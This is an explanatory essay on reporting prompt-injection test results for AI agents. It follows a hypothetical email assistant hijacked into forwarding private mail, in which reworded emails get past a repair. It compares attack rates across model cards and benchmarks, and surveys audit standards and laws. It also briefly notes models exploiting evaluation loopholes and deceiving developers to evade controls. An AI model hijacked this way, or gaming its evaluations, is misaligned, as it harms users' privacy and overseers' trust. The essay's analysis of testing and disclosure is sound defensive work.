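| Document | Writer and readers | What it contains about the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The testers, for the client | "An email posing as an administrator's notice made version 1.4 forward private messages in 6 of 20 tries. After the repair it failed in 30 tries, but 3 of 30 rewordings worked. Status: partly fixed." |
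| Summary letter | The testing firm, for business customers | "We tested the assistant in June and reported one high-severity finding, which the client has addressed." |
| System card | The client, for the public | "Outside experts tested the assistant for prompt injection, and we strengthened our safeguards in response." |
| Product announcement | The client's marketing staff, for everyone | "Independently tested to keep your inbox safe." |

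The technical report contains the text of the attack, the logs and the exact settings, so the client keeps it confidential. The summary letter, often called an attestation letter, is usually a page or two long. Business customers ask for the letter before they sign a contract, and many only need it for their files.

The most information is lost between the first two documents, where "partly fixed" becomes "addressed". Like "closed", that word doesn't necessarily mean that anyone removed the flaw. The second document also omits the numbers and the fact that rewording the email was enough to get around the repair. The system card then drops the date and the fact that the testers found anything. The announcement turns the fact that somebody ran a test into a claim about the result.

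The firm kept its letter short because customers wanted it that way, and the marketing staff may never have seen the technical report, so nobody had to lie for this to happen.

### What the client can properly withhold

Some of these cuts protect users. Three of the 30 reworded emails still worked when the testers last tried them, so publishing the wording would give attackers a working attack. Publishing the filter's rules and the scores at which it blocks a message would also help attackers. The report may also contain passwords, internal addresses, and details of the rented model that the client promised the model's provider it would keep secret.

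Anthropic gives similar reasons for leaving material out of another part of its system cards, the assessment of how its models behave. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it says it leaves out competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing a model, and claims it has not substantiated well enough. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September, Anthropic adds that it could not describe two observations by outside partners without a third party's approval.

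None of these reasons justifies withholding the number of hours and attempts, the exclusions, the dates or the status of each finding. An attacker gains very little from learning that the testers spent 96 hours on email and none on connected cloud drives. Customers need a list of untested parts because they have no other way to find out what nobody examined. The list does help attackers decide where to look, but they can already see which features the product has. An unresolved finding needs more care. The client can tell the public that one way to steal mail is only partly blocked, and tell business customers the type of attack under a confidentiality agreement.

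Anthropic also checks for omissions, using a method other companies could copy. It gave an older model, Claude Mythos 5, a near-final draft of the behaviour assessment and access to many of the company's internal discussions, then asked whether the draft misrepresented those discussions. For the September card, the model's reservations concerned "selection rather than accuracy". In July, it had found that the draft understated a measured tendency to make confident claims and later retract them, and Anthropic revised the text. A company's own model is hardly independent, so the client in the example would do better to ask the testers to compare every public sentence about their work with the technical report before publication.

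### Browser results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's browser tests show how much a single qualification can matter. For the July card, Anthropic ran ten attempts at each of 129 simulated tasks, and the agent came across hostile content in every attempt. It ran the models in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, first without safeguards and then with auto mode. In Cowork, auto mode includes probes as well as its classifier. The probes flag incoming text that looks like an injected instruction. The figures are for models with extended thinking.

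| Model | Without safeguards: attempts, scenarios | With auto mode: attempts, scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 0.08%, 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Mythos 5 and Opus 5 look equally safe with auto mode, but without it, attacks succeeded eight times as often on Mythos 5 as on Opus 5. The middle column is the relevant one for a company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models without comparable safeguards. The company would not have learned about this difference from the summary of the June Mythos 5 card, where Anthropic highlighted the model's record result on a Gray Swan benchmark. Both results are accurate, but they come from different tests.

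Neither column of the browser table covers a configuration that some of Anthropic's customers use. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so someone who uses it with auto mode off has the probes but not the classifier. For Opus 5, the rate for that combination is probably between zero and 3.70%.

In the card, Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most robust "Opus-class" model to date. Anthropic's Boris Cherny dropped that qualification in a launch remark, calling it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The broader claim holds on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 5 did better than every other model in the comparison, but Sonnet 5 did better in the browser test without safeguards and in the coding test. Willison pointed to the relevant page of the card so that readers could check the claim.

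The Decoder reported the zero under a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. The headline did not mention that the zero holds only with auto mode on. The article states this condition and gives the 3.7% and Sonnet 5's lower rate, but it does not explain who attacked the model or how.

An announcement can keep its qualifications and still be readable. When Anthropic extended its Chrome extension to more users, it published a chart of attack success rates for four models. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 8.0% by itself, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. Anthropic described the attacker, gave the number of attempts, and wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk". It also disclosed that the old safeguards had hardly helped.

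Even that chart is easy to misread. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, but 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that worked, among those the model encountered, not the chance that an attacker gets in within 100 attempts. Each bar is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successes. The post doesn't break these down by environment, so they could all have come from one or been spread over more than twenty. Anthropic's later cards give this breakdown by listing scenarios beside attempts.

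### One model, two sets of results

System cards also go out of date, sometimes within weeks. Anthropic retested Opus 5 for the September card. The table compares the results with extended thinking and without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Test of Opus 5 | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, Gray Swan's Shade attacker | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios |
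| Coding, a stronger version of Shade | no result | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, Shade | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 2.09% of attempts, 7 of 110 scenarios |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Most of these changes reflect changes in the tests. Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, while the browser test had shrunk from 129 environments to 110. The September card also says that the professional red teamers' browser attacks came from tests against an older model, Opus 4.7. The July card had described its browser test as "adaptive". If the July attacks had the same origin, the zero reported in July came from attacks that nobody had adapted to Opus 5.

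The most alarming figure, 90.93%, also needs qualifying, because Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic considers this setup much more favourable to the attacker than real life, but will use it as its main coding benchmark from now on. With the probes on, the rate fell to 18.21%, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. A product page could accurately quote Anthropic for either 0.56% or 90.93% for the same model.

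The September card also corrects an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models were thinking. The July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39% for computer use without thinking, and the corrected September test gave 3.57%. Other parts of the set-up had changed too, so the mislabelled setting may not explain the whole difference. Still, a customer who had turned thinking off would have relied on a result for a different configuration. A client that finds such an error in its own report should send a dated correction to everyone who received the original.

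The configuration can include a second model. Anthropic's safeguards against misuse sometimes flag a request as too risky for Fable 5.1 and pass it to the older Opus 4.8. The September tests were the first to include this rerouting, as users would experience it. The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1, and every success came through a response from Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic could therefore write that nobody hijacked Fable 5.1 in this test, but that distinction would not help a customer whose agent had been hijacked through Opus 4.8.

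Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards". These safeguards exist to stop users from misusing the model, but a customer might think they protect against hijacking. In the coding test of Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguard sent requests to the more vulnerable model. Anthropic said in September that it was working on the problem. The full card for Fable 5.2 covers prompt injection in a separate section, which Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists apart from the cybersecurity tests.

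A summary can also put a good result beside a bad one. In its card for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic writes that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. In the next sentence, Anthropic warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anyone who shortens that summary for a product page should keep both sentences.

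### Why the published figures don't make a ranking

OpenAI has often reported a model's resistance as a single score, the share of attacks the model withstood. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, and gives the smaller GPT-6 Luna 95.80% against indirect ones. Cross took the indirect scores from a blog's account of OpenAI's system card, without details of the attacker, the number of attempts or the safeguards in place.

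For an email assistant, the relevant figure is the 2.87% of indirect attacks that Sol failed to withstand. Cross emphasizes the 2.86-point gap between Sol's two scores and writes of injections getting through it, but that gap is the difference between scores on two separate tests.

That 2.87% doesn't show that Sol is safer than Opus 5, which scored 4.8% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Opus 5 figure is for an attacker who gets 15 attempts, and Sol's rate after 15 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87% to about 35%, depending on how much repetition helps. The two companies' attacks were also different.

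Gray Swan's benchmark avoids part of this problem because every model faces the same attacks. But Anthropic notes that Gray Swan tests other developers' models through their public interfaces, which may or may not include extra safeguards. Models used in the competitions that supplied the attacks also tend to do worse, because participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic therefore left those models out of its September comparison.

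Models can rank differently under a different set of attacks. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It includes newer models than Anthropic's September comparison and puts Google's Gemini 4 ahead.

| Model | Attack success rate, PromptArmor | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
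| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |

All the percentages fit a total of 210 test cases. If so, GPT-6 Astra failed 16 and Fable 5.2 failed 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini 4 Carbon failed only five, which is harder to attribute to chance. PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, which limits how much a model reasons, while Anthropic ran its September browser test at high effort. The companies' interests also differ, since PromptArmor's business depends on customers worrying about AI risk and Anthropic's depends on customers trusting its models.

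Readers can compare two models that faced the same attacks in the same test, with some caution about safeguards, and agreement between two such tests is stronger evidence than either alone. For example, Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both PromptArmor's test and the July version of Gray Swan's, where the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A table that takes each developer's best number from its own card does not support this kind of comparison.

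Even a perfect ranking of models would leave out the email assistant's own filter, tools and permissions.

### SOC 2 reports and certificates for agents

Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report as well as a summary letter. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls, the procedures that protect its systems and its customers' data. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

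The accountant might sample employees who left and check that each one lost access to the company's systems, or sample code changes and check that a second person reviewed them. These checks are useful to people whose email the company holds. The accountant may also look for a recent penetration test and confirm that staff followed up on its findings. But confirming that a test took place doesn't show how the assistant responds to hostile emails, so a company can have a clean SOC 2 report even if any stranger can hijack its assistant.

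A customer can learn more from reading the report than from knowing it exists. The company writes the description of the system, which may cover the servers and leave out an agent launched last month. The description may also exclude the controls of suppliers, including the model provider. The accountant lists exceptions where a control failed, and the company lists controls that customers have to run themselves. If the period covered by the report ended in March, the company may write a "bridge letter" covering the months since, but the accountant doesn't check it.

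AIUC-1 is closer to what the email assistant's customers want, because it is a standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An accredited auditor reviews the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack its agent with prompt injection and other methods. The company has to repeat the technical tests at least every quarter to keep its certificate.

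That is a real improvement on a SOC 2 report for this purpose. An insurer that pays out when a certified agent fails also has a reason to want hard tests, though this competes with its interest in having many certified customers. But a certificate shows only that an agent met the standard's requirements. It doesn't give an attack success rate, which could differ between two certified agents as much as it did between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the browser test. Quarterly testing can also miss many versions of a product that changes as often as Atlas did.

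The most likely mistake is to assume that one of these documents covers something it doesn't. A customer may think that a certificate for a company's customer service agent also covers its email assistant, or that the model provider's SOC 2 report covers the product built on the model. Customers can avoid most of these mistakes by asking which agent and version the auditor examined, which test results the certificate is based on, and how many findings were still open when the auditor issued it.

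### The minimum to report

A useful summary letter needs slightly more than the usual page. This table lists the minimum it should include, filled in for the example engagement. It contains nothing that would help an attacker repeat the attack.

| Item | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 1.4, with the model version, system prompt version, tools, permissions and filter version; memory and connectors off |
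| Dates | Test from 1 to 12 June 2026; retest on 29 and 30 June |
| Effort | Two testers for ten days, with 96 hours spent on attacks; one tester for two days of retesting |
| Access | An ordinary account for two days, then source code, architecture documents and filter scores |
| Rules | Testers' own mailboxes only; no deceiving of staff; instructions to testers available on request |
| Exclusions | Memory, connected drives, outside web pages and the web application, or 22 of the 30 combinations on the map, with a reason for each |
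| Attempts | 576, about 72 for each combination tested; testers adapted their attacks to earlier results |
| Definition of success | The harmful action took place, for example a planted secret reached an outside address |
| Unresolved findings | One, of high severity: theft of private mail, partly fixed at the retest |
| Retest method | 30 replays of the original attack, with no successes; 30 reworded versions, with three successes |
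| Changes since testing | New filter rules on 6 July, not retested; launch on 13 July |

The testers can complete every row except the last, which only the client can keep up to date. A letter written on 30 June could not have included the filter change of 6 July. The client should therefore send its own dated list of changes with the letter, and customers should ask for the list if it is missing.

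The row on attempts needs both a total and separate figures for each successful attack. Otherwise the client could accurately report six successes in 576 attempts without revealing that all six came from one email.

### Three claims rewritten

Suppose the client's marketing staff draft three sentences for the launch. The first is "Independent experts have confirmed that our assistant is secure." The testers confirmed no such thing, and they never examined most of the ways into the product. The evidence supports this instead:

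> In June 2026, two outside testers spent ten days testing how version 1.4 handles emails and attachments. They found one way to steal private emails. They did not test memory, connected drives, outside web pages or our web application.

The second draft claim is "Our assistant blocks 99% of attacks." The arithmetic is correct, because 570 of 576 attempts failed. But the testers chose those attempts, and could have raised the figure by spending another day on emails that they already knew would fail. A criminal who had the one successful email would have had a 30% success rate with it. The claim should report what happened:

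> The testers made 576 attempts and six succeeded. All six used the same email, which worked in 6 of 20 tries before we made a repair. These figures do not predict how often real attacks will succeed.

The third is "We have fixed every issue found in testing." The client has made two repairs. The first did not stop all the rewordings, and nobody outside the company has checked the second. Thirty failed replays also leave room for the original email to work up to 9.5% of the time. The accurate version is less comfortable to publish:

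> After our first repair, the original email failed in all 30 tries, but 3 of 30 reworded versions worked. We have since strengthened the filter, but outside testers have not yet checked that change.

If the marketing staff think all this is too long for a launch page, a shorter version can still be accurate: "Outside testers spent ten days attacking how our assistant handles email. They found one serious flaw, which we have reduced but may not have removed." With a link to the full table, that takes up about as much space as the three original claims. If the client is unwilling to publish the second sentence, it can delay the launch for a few days and pay for another retest.

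## What regulators ask for and what they can rely on

Customers usually have to accept the summary a company gives them, but a regulator can sometimes demand the technical report behind it. Few regulators can do so for an ordinary AI agent. The new AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train the largest models, as do the EU's most detailed rules on testing AI. The maker of an email assistant built on another company's model falls outside nearly all of these rules, although older laws on data protection and advertising still apply.

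### Four legal uses of a test

A regulator may want to see test results before a product goes on sale. It may instead require the company to publish an account of its testing, or have an auditor check whether the company followed its own safety policy. After an incident, it may look at an old test to find out what the company knew. The same test report is good evidence for some of these purposes and poor evidence for others.

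| Legal use | Example | What the authority can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | US review of medical devices | Which flaws testers found, and what the maker did about them | Whether the testers missed a serious flaw |
| Published disclosure | California's SB 53 | What the company is willing to state publicly, with penalties for misleading claims | Whether anyone outside the company has checked it |
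| Audit against the company's own framework | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | Whether the company followed its procedures | Whether those procedures are good enough |
| Evidence after an incident | EU data protection law | What the company knew, and when | Whether more testing would have prevented the incident |

### Three state laws on frontier models

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act and Illinois's law both take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first to mandate independent safety audits.

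All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. In that report, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Its framework, a separate document, must describe how it uses third parties to assess those risks and its safeguards.

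A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. One that did use them could still leave out most of the minimum a customer needs, such as how many hours they worked and what the test excluded. It could also redact trade secrets and security details, but it would have to describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

These reports also have a narrow subject, catastrophic risk, which is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. An attacker who hijacks one assistant and steals one inbox falls far below that threshold. An attack that spread between millions of assistants might reach it, but a developer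 could still complete its report without testing how its model handles a hostile email.

New York's text is nearly the same as California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in the framework, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. The larger difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication, and could use them to ask for a test's length and scope. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the legislature dropped an outside audit requirement from earlier drafts.

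Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as part of a broader shift away from relying on what developers write about themselves. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor gets unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

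The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An auditor could do all this without attacking a model. If the framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each release, the auditor can confirm that it took place, but no one has to assess whether two weeks was enough.

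The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if these two authorities request the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version, so they may know less about the evidence than the auditor whose work they rely on.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

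The EU AI Act goes further for the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through documented adversarial testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. Enforcement can include demands for information, access to models and recalls.

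Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the list and would have to show compliance another way.

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most specific terms for outside testing in any of these AI rules. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test the model unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. A developer using the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

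The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. Whether a testing firm that earns most of its income from one client meets this requirement is open to dispute. Evaluators must also get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods, twice as long as the email assistant's test. Developers may not store or analyse what the evaluators typed without the evaluators' permission, which stops a developer from secretly training its model on the test.

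The developer puts the results in a Model Report, which the European Commission's AI Office receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith and gets an interim version. It includes all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and a description of the access the evaluators had. The developer also attaches outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements allow. The AI Office sees the whole document except for redactions required by national security law, while the public may get only a summary.

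Requiring random samples prevents a developer from picking five flattering transcripts. But five samples can't show how often a rare attack works. If an attack succeeds once in 100 attempts, five random samples will include no successful attack about 95% of the time, though the AI Office can ask for more.

The code also deals with change better than the state laws. A developer must update the report if the model gains access to new tools and its capabilities change materially, or if the way products use the model changes materially. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

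Even so, an evaluator could follow the whole code without sending an agent a hostile email. The four risks that every signatory must examine are help with mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and these could include hijacking, since the code lists access to tools as a possible source of risk. Whether hijacking is included depends largely on the developer.

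| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Voluntary way to comply with AI Act duties already in force |
| Outside testing | Developer states how far it was involved | Same | Same | Expected, with two exceptions |
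| What the authority receives about tests before release | The published report | The published report | The published report, and later a redacted audit | A Model Report, almost always unredacted |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

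### A company that rents its model

The maker of the email assistant has not trained a model, so none of the three state laws applies to it. Fine-tuning a rented model would very probably not change this. The California and New York laws cover only developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, the required computing power. Illinois's definition is less explicit about whose computing power counts, so lawyers might dispute how it applies.

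In the EU, the company would become responsible for the model itself only if it modified the model heavily. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training. As the provider of an AI system, the company must tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but this duty doesn't require a security test.

If a company sold the assistant for a "high-risk" purpose, such as screening job applications, it would have to test the system before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, and protect it against attacks specific to AI. It would also have to keep signed test reports that authorities can ask to see. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to attack the product.

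Those rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into other products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same 2027 date for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include recruitment.

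Older and broader laws already apply to the company. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that handle personal data, as an assistant that reads people's mail does, to have security suited to the risk. Where appropriate, this includes a process for regularly testing their security measures. The regulation does not specify how to test or for how long, and companies do not routinely send the results to an authority. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will add security duties, including regular tests, for software products sold in the EU. The act would generally cover a downloaded email assistant, but it might not cover one that runs purely as a website.

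After a leak, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, which can then ask what the company knew about the weakness, so the old test report becomes important. In the example, the company had a report marked "partly fixed" and launched two weeks later without another retest. A company that never ordered a test would have no such report, but it would have trouble showing that it had tested its security.

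The AI laws would add little here. Under the three state laws, an incident report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain statement and, in some cases, whether it involved internal use. An incident qualifies only if it involves death, injury or the catastrophic harm described above, or if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Reports under the EU code include much more, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis with the inputs that got past the safeguards, but like the state laws, the code applies to the model's developer.

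### Banks, medical devices and card payments

Three other sectors have had explicit rules on security testing for longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. Authorities select some of them for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate attackers known to target that kind of company. Since 2023, makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet have had to submit cybersecurity information to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews devices before sale. Non-binding FDA guidance explains what test evidence to send. PCI DSS (version 4.0.1, 2024) is a private standard that card companies impose by contract on businesses that handle card data.

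| | DORA threat-led tests | FDA premarket guidance | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Several or all critical functions, on live systems; the authority approves the scope | The device and its connections; the report states what the testers covered | The edge of the card-data systems and critical systems, from inside and outside |
| Testers | External, or approved internal testers with outsiders at least every third test; the largest banks must use outsiders | The maker states their expertise and independence; outsiders are sometimes necessary | Qualified insiders or outsiders who are organisationally independent |
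| Duration and frequency | At least 12 weeks of active attack, normally every three years | No minimum; the report states the duration | No minimum length; at least once a year and after significant changes |
| Retesting | A plan for repairs, but no automatic repeat of the attack | The maker explains any finding it has not fixed | The testers repeat the test to confirm repairs |
| What goes to whom | The authority gets a summary of findings and the repair plan | The FDA gets the test report, in the original if outsiders wrote it | The company's bank or card brand gets a statement of compliance, not normally the test report |

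DORA's scope rule reduces the client's influence over the test, because a bank can't leave out its most fragile payment system without the authority noticing. At the end, the authority attests that the test followed the rules. This attestation allows authorities in other countries to accept the test, but it doesn't mean the bank is secure.

The FDA is best placed to judge the evidence because it can read the testers' own report alongside the maker's reasons for leaving flaws unfixed. It also reviews the product before anyone uses it, while DORA's tests and the yearly PCI DSS tests mostly cover systems already in use.

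These rules can affect the maker of the email assistant through its customers. If a bank uses the assistant for a critical function, DORA says their contract must require the maker to cooperate in the bank's threat-led tests. If a shop lets the assistant read messages containing card numbers, the assistant may fall within the scope of PCI DSS. Companies that sell to regulated customers may therefore have to undergo a test long before any AI law requires one.

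### What could transfer to agents, and the cost

Suppose a skilled tester costs $1,500 a day, though specialists in attacking agents may well charge more. The table covers only the testers' time, not the client's staff or the repairs.

| Test of the email assistant | Tester-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The example engagement | 20 | $30,000 |
| Two testers for the 20 business days in the EU code's example | 40 | $60,000 |
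| Two testers for one week after each of six major changes in a year | 60 | $90,000 |
| Two testers for DORA's 12 weeks of active attack | 120 | $180,000 |

The FDA's reporting practice would be the easiest to copy. In its guidance, the FDA asks for the testers' independence and expertise, along with the test's scope, duration, methods and results. A competent testing firm has all of that when it finishes, so putting it in a standard form might take another day. Finding someone to read the reports would be harder. The FDA employs reviewers and can hold up a device, but there is no comparable office for agents. Instead of reviewing every report, an authority could require companies to keep the originals, then read a random sample each year and every report from a company that has had an incident.

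PCI DSS's rule of retesting after significant changes suits agents because their models, tools and permissions change often. It would be one of the more expensive rules to adopt, at $90,000 a year in the table. Automated regression tests could cover small changes for a few hundred dollars each, and testers would then be needed only for new models, new tools and wider permissions. A regulator would have to define "significant" as those three kinds of change, because otherwise companies would call every change minor.

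A full DORA test makes sense for a bank but almost never for a start-up. But DORA also allows pooled tests, in which financial companies that share a supplier test it together. If 50 companies building agents on one model shared a $180,000 test of the provider's platform, each would pay $3,600. They would still have to test their own prompts, tools and permissions. PCI DSS similarly requires hosting companies with many customers to support those customers' penetration tests. A similar duty on model providers would help the email assistant's testers learn whether the provider's filters or the model itself had stopped an attack.

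DORA's practice of testing on live systems is harder to apply to an agent because the test could harm real users' mail. Banks limit the risk to their own customers with a small control team that knows about the test and can stop it. The maker of an agent could do the same, and restrict live attacks to the testers' own accounts.

### When a company overstates its security

A company must not mislead people about its tests, even if it had no duty to run them. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises a particular level of proof, for example by writing "tests prove", the FTC expects it to have at least that level of proof.

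In 2020, the video-calling company Zoom settled an FTC case about its security claims. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which should prevent anyone but the participants from accessing a call's content. Zoom held keys that could have given it access. The FTC's case about encryption rested on this difference between the claim and the product, and didn't depend on anyone having spied on a call. The final order, from early 2021, barred Zoom from misrepresenting its security and required a security programme with an outside assessment every two years. Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting among other things that the settlement gave users no redress.

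By that standard, the email assistant's slogan, "Independently tested to keep your inbox safe", is risky because a reasonable customer could take it to mean that the testers had found the assistant safe, which they had not. "We have fixed every issue found in testing" is worse because it is a specific claim that the company's own files contradict. The confidential technical report would probably be the FTC's best evidence.

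EU law is even more direct about tests. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars traders from misleading consumers about the results or material features of tests on a product. The scope of a security test is arguably a material feature. The directive doesn't protect business customers, who have to rely mainly on their contracts and national law.

The three state AI laws contain their own bans on materially false or misleading statements, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The bans cover statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. They would not cover a slogan about safe inboxes, even from the largest AI company.

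### Should tests before launch be mandatory?

The best argument for a mandate is that customers can't tell a good test from a bad one. A careful company that pays $60,000 for a test and delays its launch by a month competes with one that pays $5,000 for a scan, and both advertise "independent testing." Knowles, Baron and McGarr found this kind of ambiguity in ordinary penetration testing, where the technology was far more settled. A legal minimum would keep the careful company from losing business because of the extra money and time it spends on testing.

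Common minimum standards also make results easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum reports that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Even a voluntary standard can help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the EU code's terms to assess the outside testing of models from eight developers, including several that had not signed the code.

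The most serious objection to a legally required test is that customers may treat it as government approval, although it covers only the attacks somebody tried. The problem would be worst if the law set a pass mark, because companies would then have a strong incentive to choose a weak attacker, such as the older version of Gray Swan's Shade that scored zero against Claude Opus 4.6. A rule that specified only a success rate would allow this.

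Bengio and colleagues call a general form of this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. They add that models have begun to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A test written into law in 2026 could therefore become too easy within a year or two, while companies continue to pay for it.

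Small companies are least able to afford testing. The example engagement would cost a company with $300,000 in annual revenue a tenth of that revenue. The Frontier Model Forum also finds that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Testing an email assistant takes less specialised skill, but if every new agent suddenly needed an outside test, good testers would have long waiting lists and weaker firms would do the rest of the work.

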